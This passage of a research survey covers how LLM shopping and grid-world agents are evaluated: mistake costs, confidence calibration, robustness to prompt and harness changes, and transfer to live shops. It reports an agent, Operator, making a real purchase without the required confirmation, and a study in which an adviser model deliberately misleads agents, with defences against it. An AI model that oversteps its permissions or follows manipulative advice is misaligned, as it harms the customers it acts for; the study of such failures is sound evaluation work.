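Their framework also shows that a model's average success can rise while it gets worse at some tasks. In their comparison of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reward training, average success on 104 banking-support tasks rose from 47.9% to 62.4%. The model improved on 69 of the tasks but got worse on 28, and a business that relied on one of those 28 would have been better off with the old version. Across all five business areas in the test, the share of tasks solved at least once in 20 attempts hardly changed, while the share solved every time went up. Training had mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already sometimes solve.

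### What a mistake costs

In WebShop, buying nothing scores 0, while a wrong purchase can score 0.75 and never scores below 0. An agent that is unsure whether a product fits therefore gains by buying it anyway, and so does an agent that is nearly out of steps. GiGPO's training reward removes the credit for partial matches, but a wrong purchase still scores no lower than buying nothing.

A different scoring rule would give 1 for a full match, 0 for no purchase, and −c for a wrong purchase, where c is the trouble a wrong purchase causes relative to the value of a right one. For example, one agent might always buy, getting 70% of requests right and 30% wrong, with an average WebShop reward of 0.5 for the wrong purchases. A more cautious agent might get 60% right and 5% wrong, and on the other 35% tell the customer that it isn't sure instead of buying.

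| Measure | Bold agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop success rate | 70% | 60% |
| WebShop task score | 85 | 62.5 |
| New rule, c = 0.2 | 64 | 59 |
| New rule, c = 0.4 | 58 | 58 |
| New rule, c = 1 | 40 | 55 |

The new rule's scores are also on a scale of 100. The bold agent scores much higher on both WebShop measures and still leads under the new rule when mistakes carry a small penalty, but the order reverses above c = 0.4. A scented candle that the customer can give away might have a c of 0.2, while a made-to-measure blind that the shop won't take back could have a c above 1.

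Under this rule, an agent whose chance of a full match is p should buy only if p − c(1 − p) is above 0, which means

p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 1, the agent should buy only if it is more than 50% sure, and with c = 3, only if it is more than 75% sure. WebShop's own rule corresponds to a c of 0 or less, so any chance of being right justifies a purchase.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) defines abstention as a calibrated decision to refuse, ask for clarification or withhold a critical action. Abstention is harder for agents than for models that answer questions, partly because the reason to stop may appear only after several steps, and partly because some actions can't be undone. Both reasons apply to shopping. WebShop's standard requests always have an answer, so an agent that declines always fails. To measure abstention, a tester would have to add requests that no product meets.

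The reliability study measures harm separately from success, as

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

with severities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. On τ-bench, the most common violation in every model was a wrong charge or refund. The study also cites an OpenAI agent, Operator, that made a real purchase without the confirmation it was supposed to get. Even this formula can hide a serious risk. An agent that commits a minor violation in 10% of tasks scores 0.975, and so does one that commits the gravest kind in 2.5%. The study leaves safety out of its overall reliability score for a similar reason, that averages bury rare disasters.

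WebShop testers could use recordings they already have to check whether agents spent more money than they were allowed to. Each recording shows the product, options and price, so over-budget purchases are easy to count.

MiniGrid's reward also fails to separate harmful failures from harmless ones. An agent that walks into lava and one that runs out of time both earn 0. If the agent represented a robot in a building, the first failure would destroy the robot, while the second would only waste time. An agent with few steps left also loses no reward by taking a risky path along the edge of the lava. When a prompted model succeeds in 10% of lava episodes, as in Six and colleagues' experiment, the success rate alone doesn't show how the other 90% ended. Reporting lava deaths and timeouts separately would be easy.

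### How to score an agent's confidence

The cautious agent above is useful only if it can tell which purchases are doubtful. Testers usually check this by asking the agent to rate its confidence that it will succeed, from 0 to 1, and comparing the ratings with the results.

Calibration means that the numbers are right on average. Of the purchases an agent makes with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual measure sorts episodes into bins by confidence and computes

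calibration error = Σ (share of episodes in the bin) × |success rate in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Discrimination is the ability to tell successes from failures. AUROC measures it as the chance that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence has a calibration error of 0 but an AUROC of 0.5, so its confidence can't help anyone decide which orders to check.

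A proper scoring rule rewards the agent most, on average, for reporting what it really believes. One example is the Brier score, (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence, y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and lower is better. If the true chance is p, the expected score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is lowest when c = p. With a true chance of 70%, reporting 0.7 gives 0.21 and reporting certainty gives 0.30. The plain difference |c − y| lacks this property. Under that rule, honesty would cost 0.42 and false certainty only 0.30, so a system trained on it would learn to exaggerate.

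### Confidence at every WebShop step

*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, May 2026) applies proper scoring rules to whole episodes. At each step, the agent states its chance of eventual success, F. The step's score is ln F if the episode succeeds and ln(1 − F) if it fails, so a confidence of 0.9 scores −0.11 if the episode succeeds and −2.30 if it fails. The episode's score is a weighted sum of the step scores, and early steps count most because an early warning leaves more time to act. In a four-step episode, the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

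They ran Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, on 500 WebShop episodes with a limit of 30 steps.

| How the episode ended | Episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent finished and got a result | 163 |
| It reached the step limit | 145 |
| It wrote output that the harness could not read | 192 |

Only a third of the episodes finished. Raghu and colleagues excluded the 192 with unreadable output and compared the finished episodes, which took about 10 steps on average, with the 145 that reached the 30-step limit. Average confidence in the two groups differed by only 0.007, so it was almost no help in predicting which episodes would run out of steps. If the comparison uses recalibrated scores, which usually cover a narrow range, the gap in the agent's original confidence scores may have been larger.

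On the finished episodes, the recalibrated confidence scored −0.816. A constant confidence of 50% would have scored ln 0.5, or −0.693, so the agent's figures were worse than no information. Including the episodes that reached the limit as failures, with no other change, improved the score to −0.657. Evaluations of confidence that drop unfinished episodes leave out the cases where a warning would have been most useful.

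The same paper shows why discrimination and calibration need separate measures. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, Gemma's stated confidence clustered around 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00, but it succeeded 44% of the time. Recalibration changed those three values to 0.33, 0.34 and 0.47. AUROC stayed at about 0.6 because recalibration barely changed the ranking of the episodes, but the proper score improved greatly. A rule such as "ask the customer below 80%" would not have triggered for most of the original values, but would have triggered for all the corrected ones.

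*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result in WebShop. A plain ReAct agent's confidence was badly calibrated, with an error of about 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its confidence at the last step separated successes from failures well, with an AUROC of 0.86. The AUROC was 0.76 for average confidence over the episode and 0.61 for the lowest confidence at any step.

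This is compatible with the finding about Gemma. Raghu and colleagues used confidence from the whole episode to compare finished episodes with those that reached the step limit. Zhang and colleagues compared successes with failures, and their best signal came from the end of the episode. By then, a shopping agent has usually chosen a product and can check it against the request. Low confidence earlier may only mean that the first search went badly.

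Zhang and colleagues also used confidence to steer the agent. At every step, the agent records its confidence and its doubts, which it can read later. When confidence falls below a threshold, it generates three alternatives and takes the action with the most confident support. Success in WebShop rose from 29.3% to 42.9%, and the last-step calibration error fell to 0.19. In ALFWorld, however, reconsidering raised the agent's confidence most in episodes that went on to fail, so requiring an agent to reconsider until it is confident may lead it to convince itself of a bad plan.

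The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that high confidence in each step does not imply high confidence in the whole task. If an agent is rightly 95% sure of each of ten steps and any error makes the task fail, its chance of success is about 60%.

Early confidence also failed to predict the outcome of much longer tasks. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on web research and expert-level questions, some of which took dozens of steps. Last-step confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85, close to the WebShop figure. Halfway through, none of the signals tested exceeded 0.60, and even 90% of the way through, none reached 0.70. The paper attributes this to agents repeatedly changing direction. In BrowseComp, a set of hard web searches, 87% of episodes contained at least one explicit change of direction, so confidence at the halfway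 point often referred to a line of search that the agent later dropped.

The study did not include WebShop or MiniGrid. A trained WebShop agent that buys after four actions has few chances to change direction, but one that rewrites its queries might show the same pattern.

Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence is low. That works for a research question, where a bad answer can be discarded. In a shop, the last step spends money, so the harness would have to obtain the agent's confidence before submitting its click on "Buy Now". WebShop would be a good place to test this, since pausing has no downside there and every purchase is scored.

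### Why simulators suit these measurements

Most of the gaps described here are in how people report WebShop and MiniGrid results, and the environments make these gaps easy to fill. Measuring consistency in a real shop would mean buying and returning the same item eight times, while prices and stock changed between orders. In WebShop, attempting 100 requests eight times each produces 800 episodes and requires only computing time.

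The tester can also keep the conditions identical by fixing MiniGrid's seeds and WebShop's price limits and clearing the agent's memory between attempts. Any difference between two runs then comes from the agent or the software that runs it. The tester should use the model settings that customers will get. The reliability study set the models' randomness to zero where possible, and it notes that this may overstate their reliability in normal use.

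Exact replay also lets a tester measure an agent's chance of success from a given step, which is hard to do elsewhere. The tester repeats the recorded actions up to that step, lets the agent continue from there many times, and counts how often it succeeds. The agent's stated confidence at that step should match this chance. Raghu and colleagues did this for 87 question-answering episodes that had run out of steps, with up to ten continuations each. The average chance of success was 24%. About two-thirds of the episodes never succeeded, but nearly a quarter succeeded more than half the time, so it would have been wrong to treat them all as failures.

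MiniGrid allows a further check, because the tester often knows the right probability without running anything. In the search for the key, an agent that has seen five bare tiles and a closed box should put the chance that the key is in the box at one in seven. If it says 50%, its belief is wrong, even if it then opens the box and finds the key.

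## How agents fare when the task or the surroundings change

Repeating a task under fixed conditions shows how consistently an agent performs. How well it copes with new conditions is measured by robustness, which is its success rate after a change divided by its success rate before.

An agent whose success rate drops from 80% to 60% has a robustness of 0.75, and so does one whose rate drops from 4% to 3%. On 100 tasks, the second drop is a difference of only one success, so the ratio means little without the two success rates.

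| What changes | Example in WebShop | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | the worked example shows a different kind of purchase | the store and the permitted actions |
| Harness | the agent has to write "press" instead of "click" | the store, and what each action does |
| Rules of the environment | "Buy Now" leads to an advertisement | the request |
| Reliability of information | an adviser recommends a bad product | the store's rules |

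A new prompt or harness doesn't change how hard the task is, as long as the agent still gets the information it needs. New rules or unreliable information can make the task harder, so even an ideal agent might do somewhat worse.

### Changing the examples in the prompt

ReAct's prompt for ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, contains two worked examples with written thoughts. ALFWorld has six types of chore, and both examples always match the type of the task that follows, so an agent that has to heat something sees two examples of heating.

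In *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025) changed one part of this prompt at a time. They moved all the thoughts to the start of each example, or replaced them with a stock placebo phrase about taking a deep breath and working step by step. They also replaced words in the examples with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", and swapped in examples of other chores. The GPT-3.5 models attempted 134 tasks and the other two attempted 60.

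| Prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples without thoughts | 34% | 44% | 70% | 43% |
| Original ReAct prompt | 28% | 51% | 27% | 57% |
| All thoughts at the start | 47% | 62% | 40% | 50% |
| Placebo thoughts | 30% | 41% | 37% | 30% |
| Synonyms in the examples | 2% | 48% | 10% | 50% |
| One example of another chore | 28% | 18% | 20% | 60% |
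| Both examples of another chore | 2% | 5% | 3% | 7% |

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the thoughts matter little and that success comes from how closely the examples resemble the task. The evidence on thoughts is mixed. GPT-4 did best without any, but the placebo nearly halved Claude's success rate, a drop too large to be chance.

There is stronger evidence that the examples need to resemble the task. Every model failed almost completely when neither example in the prompt matched the type of chore. A prompt with six examples, one for each type, worked about as well as the original for most of the models that could fit it in their context window, so irrelevant examples do little harm if the prompt also includes a relevant one.

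One objection is that the examples also teach the commands, so an agent that has only seen objects put on shelves may not know how to word an instruction to the microwave. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because GPT-3.5 Instruct also did worse in two further tests where the examples contained the commands it needed. After examples of putting away one object, its success at putting away two fell from 52% to 9%. After examples of heating, which include putting an object somewhere, its success at simply putting an object somewhere fell from 18% to 0%.

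The WebShop half of the study shows much less. Every model scored between 1% and 8% with every prompt, whereas PaLM-540B had reached 40% with ReAct. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that scores were low because their randomly drawn requests no longer resembled the example in the prompt. But ReAct's original test requests came from the same pool, and the study varied how closely the examples resembled the task only in ALFWorld. Other researchers have since measured about 29% for plain ReAct in WebShop, so something else in the set-up probably held every score down. The set-up did affect a score in ALFWorld, where GPT-4o got zero because it wrote justifications before its actions and the harness couldn't parse the output.

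These experiments date from 2024, and newer models may depend less on examples. The GiGPO prompt for WebShop and BALROG's prompt for BabyAI contain no examples, so agents using them can't be copying one. But training could create a similar dependence if a model practises with one set of commands and then has to use another.

### Changing the harness

In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents by renaming their actions. In one version, WebShop's "click" became "press" and "search" became "find". In another, the names were meaningless symbols. The prompt explained what each new name did, and the store didn't change.

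The table gives scores out of 100. The first three agents used AgentBench's version of WebShop and the last two used AgentGym's, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

| Agent | Trained on recorded episodes | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | no | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | no | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 |
| AgentLM-70B | yes | 50.2 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | yes | 85.8 | 50.6 | 75.0 |
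| Qwen3-8B | yes | 86.4 | 80.4 | 84.7 |

The scores of all three sizes of AgentLM, a family of Llama 2 models trained on recordings from AgentBench, collapsed when actions were renamed. In AgentGym's store, one trained agent kept writing "click" although the environment replied each time that it should use "press". But Qwen3-8B, which scored only 10.8 before training, stayed above 80 after training under both sets of new names, so most of what it learned was about shopping rather than particular words. In BabyAI, no trained agent lost more than 10 points on average across the two renamings.

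It isn't clear why AgentLM did so much worse. When Gu and colleagues let it use either the old or the new names in WebShop, it used both about equally often, so a fixed preference for the old names can't be the full explanation. Models without this kind of training can also do worse, as GPT-5-mini's result with symbols shows.

*UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) made a larger change than renaming actions. It replaced the whole harness, moving tasks from seven benchmarks into a common one while keeping each benchmark's own rule for success. In the new harness, the model acted through structured tool calls, filling in the fields of a named function.

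| Tasks | Model | Original harness | Common harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench's WebShop | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.1 | 56.5 |
| AgentBench's WebShop | Llama-2-70B | 5.6 | 54.9 |
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-4o | 61.2 | 28.7 |
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.0 | 55.7 |
| τ²-bench, retail | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.1 | 45.6 |

Some scores rose and others fell, and in τ-bench's retail tasks the ranking of the two models reversed. The original figures come from the benchmarks' own reports, so other details may differ too. Even so, Llama 2's 49-point gain in WebShop suggests that its old score mostly measured how well it could follow the old format.

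A common harness suits some models better than others. On the same shopping tasks, Gemini 3 Flash scored 52.0, Qwen3-235B 40.6, GPT-5-mini 40.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 32.0, all below Llama 2, a model from 2023. It is unlikely that all four are worse at the task. The harness allowed 20 steps, and GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 used more than 16 on average, so many of their episodes probably ended before they bought anything.

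Results also changed when the harness stayed the same but the web pages were different. Zhu and colleagues ran two sets of research tasks on the live web and again on saved copies of the pages. All four results were higher with the saved copies, by between 7 and 38 points. On the live web, pages had disappeared, sites blocked automated visitors, and advertisements used up the space for text. The saved collection was also easier to search because it came from the tasks' reference sources, so the difference can't be attributed to the live web's instability alone. WebShop avoids this instability because its catalogue is frozen.

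### Changing the store's rules

Agents seem to cope better with clutter than with changes in what their actions do. *StressWeb* (2026) reports that most web agents kept around 80% or more of their normal performance despite noise, failures and pop-ups. They struggled when familiar actions had new effects. Some gave up early, while others kept repeating an action that no longer worked.

Yin and Du introduced a change of this kind in WebShop to test agents with long-term memory. In their version, "Buy Now" leads to an advertisement page with several buttons, only one of which completes the purchase. After the agents had built up memories of the right button, the researchers twice changed which button was right. Each figure for GPT-4o below comes from twenty rounds.

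| Memory | Before the change | After the first change | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 5% | 0% |
| Plain record of past steps | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| Record that fades with time | 85% | 20% | 20% |
| Plain record, checked by GLOVE | 85% | 85% | 95% |

The plain memory failed because its records, accurate when the agent stored them, were out of date after the change. The agent had recorded that a certain button completed the purchase, so it kept pressing that button. After the change, GPT-4o did hardly any better without a memory, but some other models did. After the first change, Llama 3.3 70B succeeded in half the rounds without a memory and in none with a plain memory.

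A subtler version kept the pages the same but changed the meaning of "warm color" in the request from yellow to red. The agent could detect this change only from its reward. GPT-4o's score fell from 100 to 75 with a plain memory but rose from 82.5 to 87.5 without a memory.

An outdated memory can also keep an agent from discovering that the memory is wrong. Yin and Du show this in FrozenLake, a small grid game in which the agent must avoid holes. In one layout, moving down from a certain square led into a hole. The same move was safe in the next layout, but an agent that stored only the latest result of each move never tried it in 381 actions, so its record was never corrected.

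GLOVE, their remedy, treats each memory as a guess about how the environment behaves:

1. After an action, it looks up what happened when the agent took the same action in the same situation before.
2. If the new result is rare or absent among the stored ones, it counts a surprise.
3. After enough surprises in a row, it repeats the action several times and records what happens.
4. It deletes the old records for that action and stores the new results.

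WebShop is deterministic, so repeating an action once is enough to check a doubtful record. In a real shop, repeating an action might place a second order. GLOVE can instead hide the record and wait for new evidence. This took longer in FrozenLake, where the agent recovered from the two changes at episodes 32 and 54, compared with 26 and 45 when it could repeat actions freely.

Wiping the memory at regular intervals is simpler, but it also erases records that are still correct. In FrozenLake, an agent that cleared its memory every 30 steps won 7 of 20 games after the second change, while an agent with GLOVE won 15.

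### A grid that misleads the agent

The agent could trust its observations in Yin and Du's tests, but not in the grid game that Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) used in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*. The game resembles a harsher version of MiniGrid. The agent sees a five-by-five area and has limited energy to collect three key fragments and leave through a door.

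The game may misreport up to 20% of the cells the agent sees, and up to 10% of the agent's moves may fail. Every 25 steps, conditions change, which can make actions less reliable or increase the penalty for taking them. Every 50 steps, the game moves the agent to another place. Every 100 steps, the agent's own abilities change, so that it slips more often or incurs a larger penalty for looking around. Dangerous tiles can spread, and "rule tiles" turn into a key, a hazard or nothing according to rules hidden from the agent.

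Five models played 50 games on each size of grid with all of this switched on.

| Model | 6 by 6 | 8 by 8 | 10 by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka describe a large gap between solving the task and coping with these conditions, but its size is uncertain. Their main results cover only games with every difficulty switched on. Their tests of single difficulties use five games per setting, so one game changes a result by 20 percentage points. Some difficulties even seemed to help. GPT-5.2 won nearly all its games when the game moved it every ten steps, perhaps because it saw more of the map without having to explore.

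The rankings are also uncertain. With 50 games, a success rate near 40% has a margin of error of about 14 points, which is larger than most of the differences among the top four models.

Even a perfect player may be unable to win 100% of games. The standard map starts with two visible key fragments, so the third has to come from a rule tile or a hidden cell. Each of the two rule tiles yields a fragment at most half the time, so both will fail in at least a quarter of games. A perfect player would lose those games unless a hidden cell contained a fragment.

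The game tests how agents handle changes to their own abilities less than its design suggests. Apart from Qwen3's single win, successful games took between 23 and 85 steps on average, so most probably ended before the first such change at step 100.

The models dealt with uncertainty differently. GPT-5 mini spent more of its early steps looking around and finished its successful games in the fewest steps. Qwen3 used so much energy trying out tiles that it ran short.

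### Bad advice

Someone may want a shopping agent to choose badly, whereas noise in a grid is random. *AgentPerturb* (2026), which alters the information given to agents in office and tool-use tasks, reports that agents rarely question this information and often pass on errors without checking them.

Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues studied deliberate deception in *Under the Influence* (2026). In their shopping task, the agent has to find the best deal among four real listings for the same item, one of which is a scam. In the navigation task, it has to follow links to a safe download while avoiding sites with viruses. In a third task, it has to pick a safe repair for a piece of software. Another model, GPT-5, has the right answer and sends the agent advice at every step, either to help or to mislead it.

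Without advice, six models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, each averaged between 67% and 74% success across shopping, navigation and software tasks. Misleading advice lowered success by 46 percentage points in shopping, 50 in navigation and 26 in software, while helpful advice raised the overall average to 91%. Every model did worse on average when misled, but the exact figures could easily change because there were only ten shopping tasks and four navigation tasks. The agent's instructions introduced the adviser, which may have made the adviser's suggestions look more trustworthy than a stranger's message on a web page.

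The agents could tell helpful suggestions from misleading ones when asked. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated the helpful ones +0.54 on average and the misleading ones −0.47. They apparently didn't make this judgement, or didn't act on it, unless the harness required it.

Robinson and colleagues tried two remedies. A warning in the prompt that the advice might be manipulative recovered 18 points on average. A special harness recovered 36. It asks the model for its own choice without showing it the advice, and separately asks for a rating v of the action the adviser recommends. It then updates its trust in the adviser, λ, which starts at 0.5:

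P = λ(1 + v) / [λ(1 + v) + (1 − λ)(1 − v)]

new λ = λ + 0.5 · |v| · (P − λ)

P is the probability that the adviser is helpful, given the rating. If the two choices differ, the harness uses the adviser's choice only when λ is higher than τ, the model's usual success rate without advice.

Both remedies also reduced the benefit of good advice, by about 16 points for the warning and 17 for the harness. The drop with the harness follows from the formula. A shopping task has just one decision, and if trust starts afresh each time, a positive rating v raises λ to 0.5 + v²/4. With τ at 0.7, the harness follows the adviser against the model's own choice only if v is above 0.89. The average rating for helpful advice was well below that, so in the shopping task the harness protects the agent largely by ignoring the adviser.

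### Which tests need new code

Testers can make some of these changes with WebShop and MiniGrid as they are.

| Change | WebShop | MiniGrid |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks of the same kind | other requests, or a new seed for prices and price limits | a new seed for the layout |
| Prompt, action names, memory or step limit | harness only | harness only |
| Actions that sometimes go wrong | new code | an existing add-on |
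| Different rules | new code | new code |
| False observations or misleading advice | new code between the store and the agent | new code between the grid and the agent |

A new seed changes much less in WebShop than in MiniGrid. It changes the prices and price limits but not the products or requests. Testers can also hold the prices and limits fixed by setting the seed, as in *Repairs for Whom?* (2026). Changing the seed is a narrow test, but it is useful for agents with a memory, because a purchase that once earned the full reward may now be over budget.

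MiniGrid's add-on replaces the agent's chosen action with a random one in a share of steps that the tester sets. A random draw from the seven actions matches the chosen one a seventh of the time, so a setting of 10% changes the action in about 8.6% of steps. The agent isn't told when this happens and has to infer it from the next view. Kumar and colleagues' belief program for BabyAI would probably fail this test because it calculates the agent's heading from the turns the agent chose. After one random turn, it would put everything the agent then saw in the wrong place.

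## Whether success carries over outside the simulators

Testers can modify WebShop and MiniGrid in many ways, but they are still testing agents in a simulator. Someone who wants an agent to buy things in a real shop needs to know whether a higher simulator score predicts better performance there, and for which parts of the task.

An agent's WebShop score might predict its success rate in real shops, so that an agent that succeeds on 75% of WebShop requests also gets 75% of real orders right. Or the scores might predict only which of two agents will do better in a real shop, even if both do worse there than in WebShop. A reliable ranking is enough to choose between two agents, but it doesn't show whether the better one is good enough to use. Either prediction may also hold for one skill, such as picking a product, but not for another, such as finding out whether the shop takes returns.

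Even the ranking of some agents may not hold outside the simulators. Small models trained on WebShop beat much larger models that weren't, mostly because their training fits them to that store and its harness. That advantage could disappear in a shop that neither group was trained on.

### WebShop agents on Amazon and eBay

The WebShop team tried its own agents on live sites in 2022. Yao and colleagues took 100 of the test requests and ran the fixed rule and two trained agents on amazon.com and ebay.com, with no further training. A set of scripts stood between the agent and the shop:

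1. The scripts fetched a live page and extracted the title, price and options.
2. They rebuilt the page in WebShop's plain format and listed the permitted actions.
3. The agent chose an action.
4. The scripts turned the action into the address of the next live page.

The agents searched for and opened products on the live sites, so they dealt with real search engines and product descriptions. When an agent selected an option or pressed the buy button, however, the scripts recorded the choice for scoring and, for safety, sent nothing to the shop.

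| Shopper | Success in WebShop | On Amazon | On eBay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 9.6% | 19% | 7% |
| Agent trained on demonstrations | 29.1% | 27% | 21% |
| The same agent after training on rewards | 28.7% | 25% | 21% |
| Humans | 59.6% | 65% | 40% |

The trained agents did almost as well on Amazon as in WebShop and somewhat worse on eBay. People also did much worse on eBay, so part of the drop comes from the site. The WebShop paper notes that eBay doesn't allow some of WebShop's categories, such as food, and that its search engine sometimes returned nothing for a long query.

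With 100 requests, the margin of error on a success rate of 25% is about 8 points. The trained agents' lead over the fixed rule on eBay is too large to be chance, but their lead of 6 to 8 points on Amazon could be.

The fixed rule's success rate doubled on Amazon, which the team attributes to Amazon's better search engine. But the products it bought matched the requests less well than in WebShop, both on attributes (45.6 out of 100, down from 66.6) and on type (66.2, down from 80.5). Its score for options was 38.0, although the rule never selects an option. The people scoring the purchases presumably gave credit when the page already showed the right size or colour. That would explain much of the improvement, and it would mean that the trained agents' smaller lead on Amazon is due more to scoring than to search.

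Scoring complicates the other comparisons too. Live products don't have WebShop's hidden labels, so the team applied the formula by hand. People scored 88.2 on Amazon this way, which is higher than their automatic score of 82.1 on WebShop but slightly below the 89.9 that reviewers gave the experts when checking the scoring rule. If hand scoring raised the agents' scores by as much, their performance fell more in the move to Amazon than the table suggests.

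One weakness seen in WebShop did carry over to the other two stores. In all three, training on rewards raised the agent's average score but lowered its score for options. On eBay, for example, the average rose from 58.2 to 62.3 while the option score fell from 52.3 to 39.5.

The agent's mistakes also carried over to the real site. On Amazon, the agent trained on demonstrations was asked for the white blackout shades, 66 inches by 66. It opened a 36-by-64-inch shade, read its features, went back and searched again, then bought a six-pack of shades measuring 36 by 72 inches. The team presents this episode as evidence that exploratory behaviour carries over to a real site. The behaviour did carry over, but the agent still bought the wrong size.

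Speed is the best argument for using such an agent despite its errors. People took an average of 815 seconds per request on Amazon, while the trained agents took less than 8. A customer who checks the agent's choice before paying might accept a high error rate to save that time.

These agents were much smaller and simpler than today's language-model agents, which can revise their queries and so may adapt better to a new search engine. But the 2022 agents had learned from human shoppers, while models trained with GiGPO learn mainly from WebShop's rewards. The GiGPO-trained models tend to buy the first product they open, which could hurt their performance more in an unfamiliar shop.

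### From MiniGrid to a three-dimensional world

Miniworld is a three-dimensional counterpart to MiniGrid, with rooms, doors and coloured objects. The agent sees a small colour picture from its own position instead of a grid from above. In both worlds it can turn, move forward and pick things up, and in Miniworld it can also step backwards.

Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Minigrid & Miniworld*, tested whether training in MiniGrid helps an agent in Miniworld. They used PPO to train an agent in MiniGrid to follow instructions such as "go to the blue key". They then built the same task in Miniworld and started a new agent there with some of the first agent's weights.

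The agent had four parts: a mission encoder that processed the instruction, an image encoder that processed the view, an actor that chose the action, and a critic that estimated future reward. The researchers reused six combinations of the mission encoder, actor and critic, always with a new image encoder. They tried each combination twice, once letting the reused weights change during further training and once freezing them, for a total of 12 experiments.

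All the agents then trained in Miniworld for 200,000 steps. The measure of success was

transfer improvement = (area with reused weights − area from scratch) / area from scratch

where "area" means the area under the curve of reward against training time. If an agent that starts from scratch averages a reward of 0.50 over the whole of training, an improvement of 4% means an average of 0.52, and a loss of 31% means 0.345. The table gives the average improvement for each combination, with the standard deviation in brackets.

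| Reused parts | Weights can change | Weights frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | +4.0% (3.2) | +2.8% (2.7) |
| Critic and mission encoder | +3.2% (2.8) | 0.0% (4.0) |
| Mission encoder | +0.1% (6.8) | −3.8% (8.4) |
| Actor | −8.9% (14.4) | −4.7% (15.0) |
| Actor and mission encoder | −20.7% (13.9) | −13.2% (9.6) |
| All three | −9.5% (9.2) | −31.0% (16.5) |

The best result is a gain of 4%, not much larger than its standard deviation. In every experiment that reused the actor, the part that decides what to do, learning was slower on average. This may be because the actor had learned to respond to signals from MiniGrid's image encoder, and signals from a new encoder don't mean the same things.

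The researchers also tested whether practice in MiniGrid helped people in Miniworld, using a task with four rooms and a green target. Five people played ten episodes in MiniGrid and then ten in Miniworld, and another five went straight to Miniworld. The first group's average reward in Miniworld was 0.87 and the second group's was 0.90, so the practice didn't visibly help people either. However, the groups were tiny, and nearly everyone did well, which left little room for improvement.

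Neither experiment shows much about language models. A prompted model has no weights trained on MiniGrid to reuse, and it often receives the scene as text. If a program described a Miniworld room as "a red ball 2 steps forward", the model would face nearly the same problem as in BabyAI. The new difficulty would be turning the picture into accurate words, which a text version of MiniGrid doesn't test. The results are more relevant to a model trained on rewards in a grid world, since they show that training in one world can slow learning in another with the same instructions and almost the same actions.

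### What WebShop leaves out

The live test covered only the parts of shopping that WebShop contains. A real purchase involves others.

| Missing from WebShop | What the score therefore cannot show |
|---|---|
| Payment | whether the agent uses the right card and address and pays the agreed amount |
| Delivery | whether the total includes shipping and the order will arrive in time |
| Returns | whether the customer can undo a mistake, and at what cost |
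| Reviews | whether the agent notices that buyers contradict the seller's description |
| Sponsored listings | whether the agent prefers a product because the seller paid for its position |
| Deceptive sellers | whether the agent recognises a false offer or a fake shop |
| Several shops | whether the agent finds the same product cheaper elsewhere |
| A customer who can answer questions | whether the agent finds out what the request left unsaid |

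Some of these could change an agent's choice as well as add steps after it. For example, language models tend to favour products near the top of a page, and sellers can pay for a sponsored listing there. Yao and colleagues say that future instructions should use customer reviews.

Newer tests add several of the missing parts. WebMall, from 2025, includes a checkout and several shops. GPT-5.4 had much more trouble comparing the shops' prices than checking out.

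*ShoppingComp* (2025) uses real products and requests with many constraints. Thirty-five experts prepared its 145 tasks, which test whether an agent can find the right products, write a report on them as an expert would, and make decisions that affect safety. GPT-5.2 scored 17.76% and Gemini 3 Pro 15.82%, though stronger models have come out since. These scores can't be compared with WebShop success rates to measure how much performance is lost in transfer, because the tasks and scoring differ.

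In *EComAgentBench* (June 2026), the customer leaves some requirements out of the request. The agent can find them in a customer profile or by asking up to ten questions, and it has 100 steps for searching. It succeeds if it recommends the target product or one that meets every condition on a checklist. Nearly every model read the profile, but the models still did worse on hidden requirements than on stated ones, so they had trouble using the information rather than getting it.

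Models that asked questions at the start nearly always finished their tasks, but they met no more of the hidden requirements than models that searched at length. The models that searched at length checked more but ran out of steps more often, and one of them, a Claude Opus model, finished only 84.6% of its tasks. Tasks that depended on reviews were among the hardest, while plain product search was among the easiest. WebShop tests product search and leaves out reviews, so it may be testing the easier part of the job.

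### Copies of real shops

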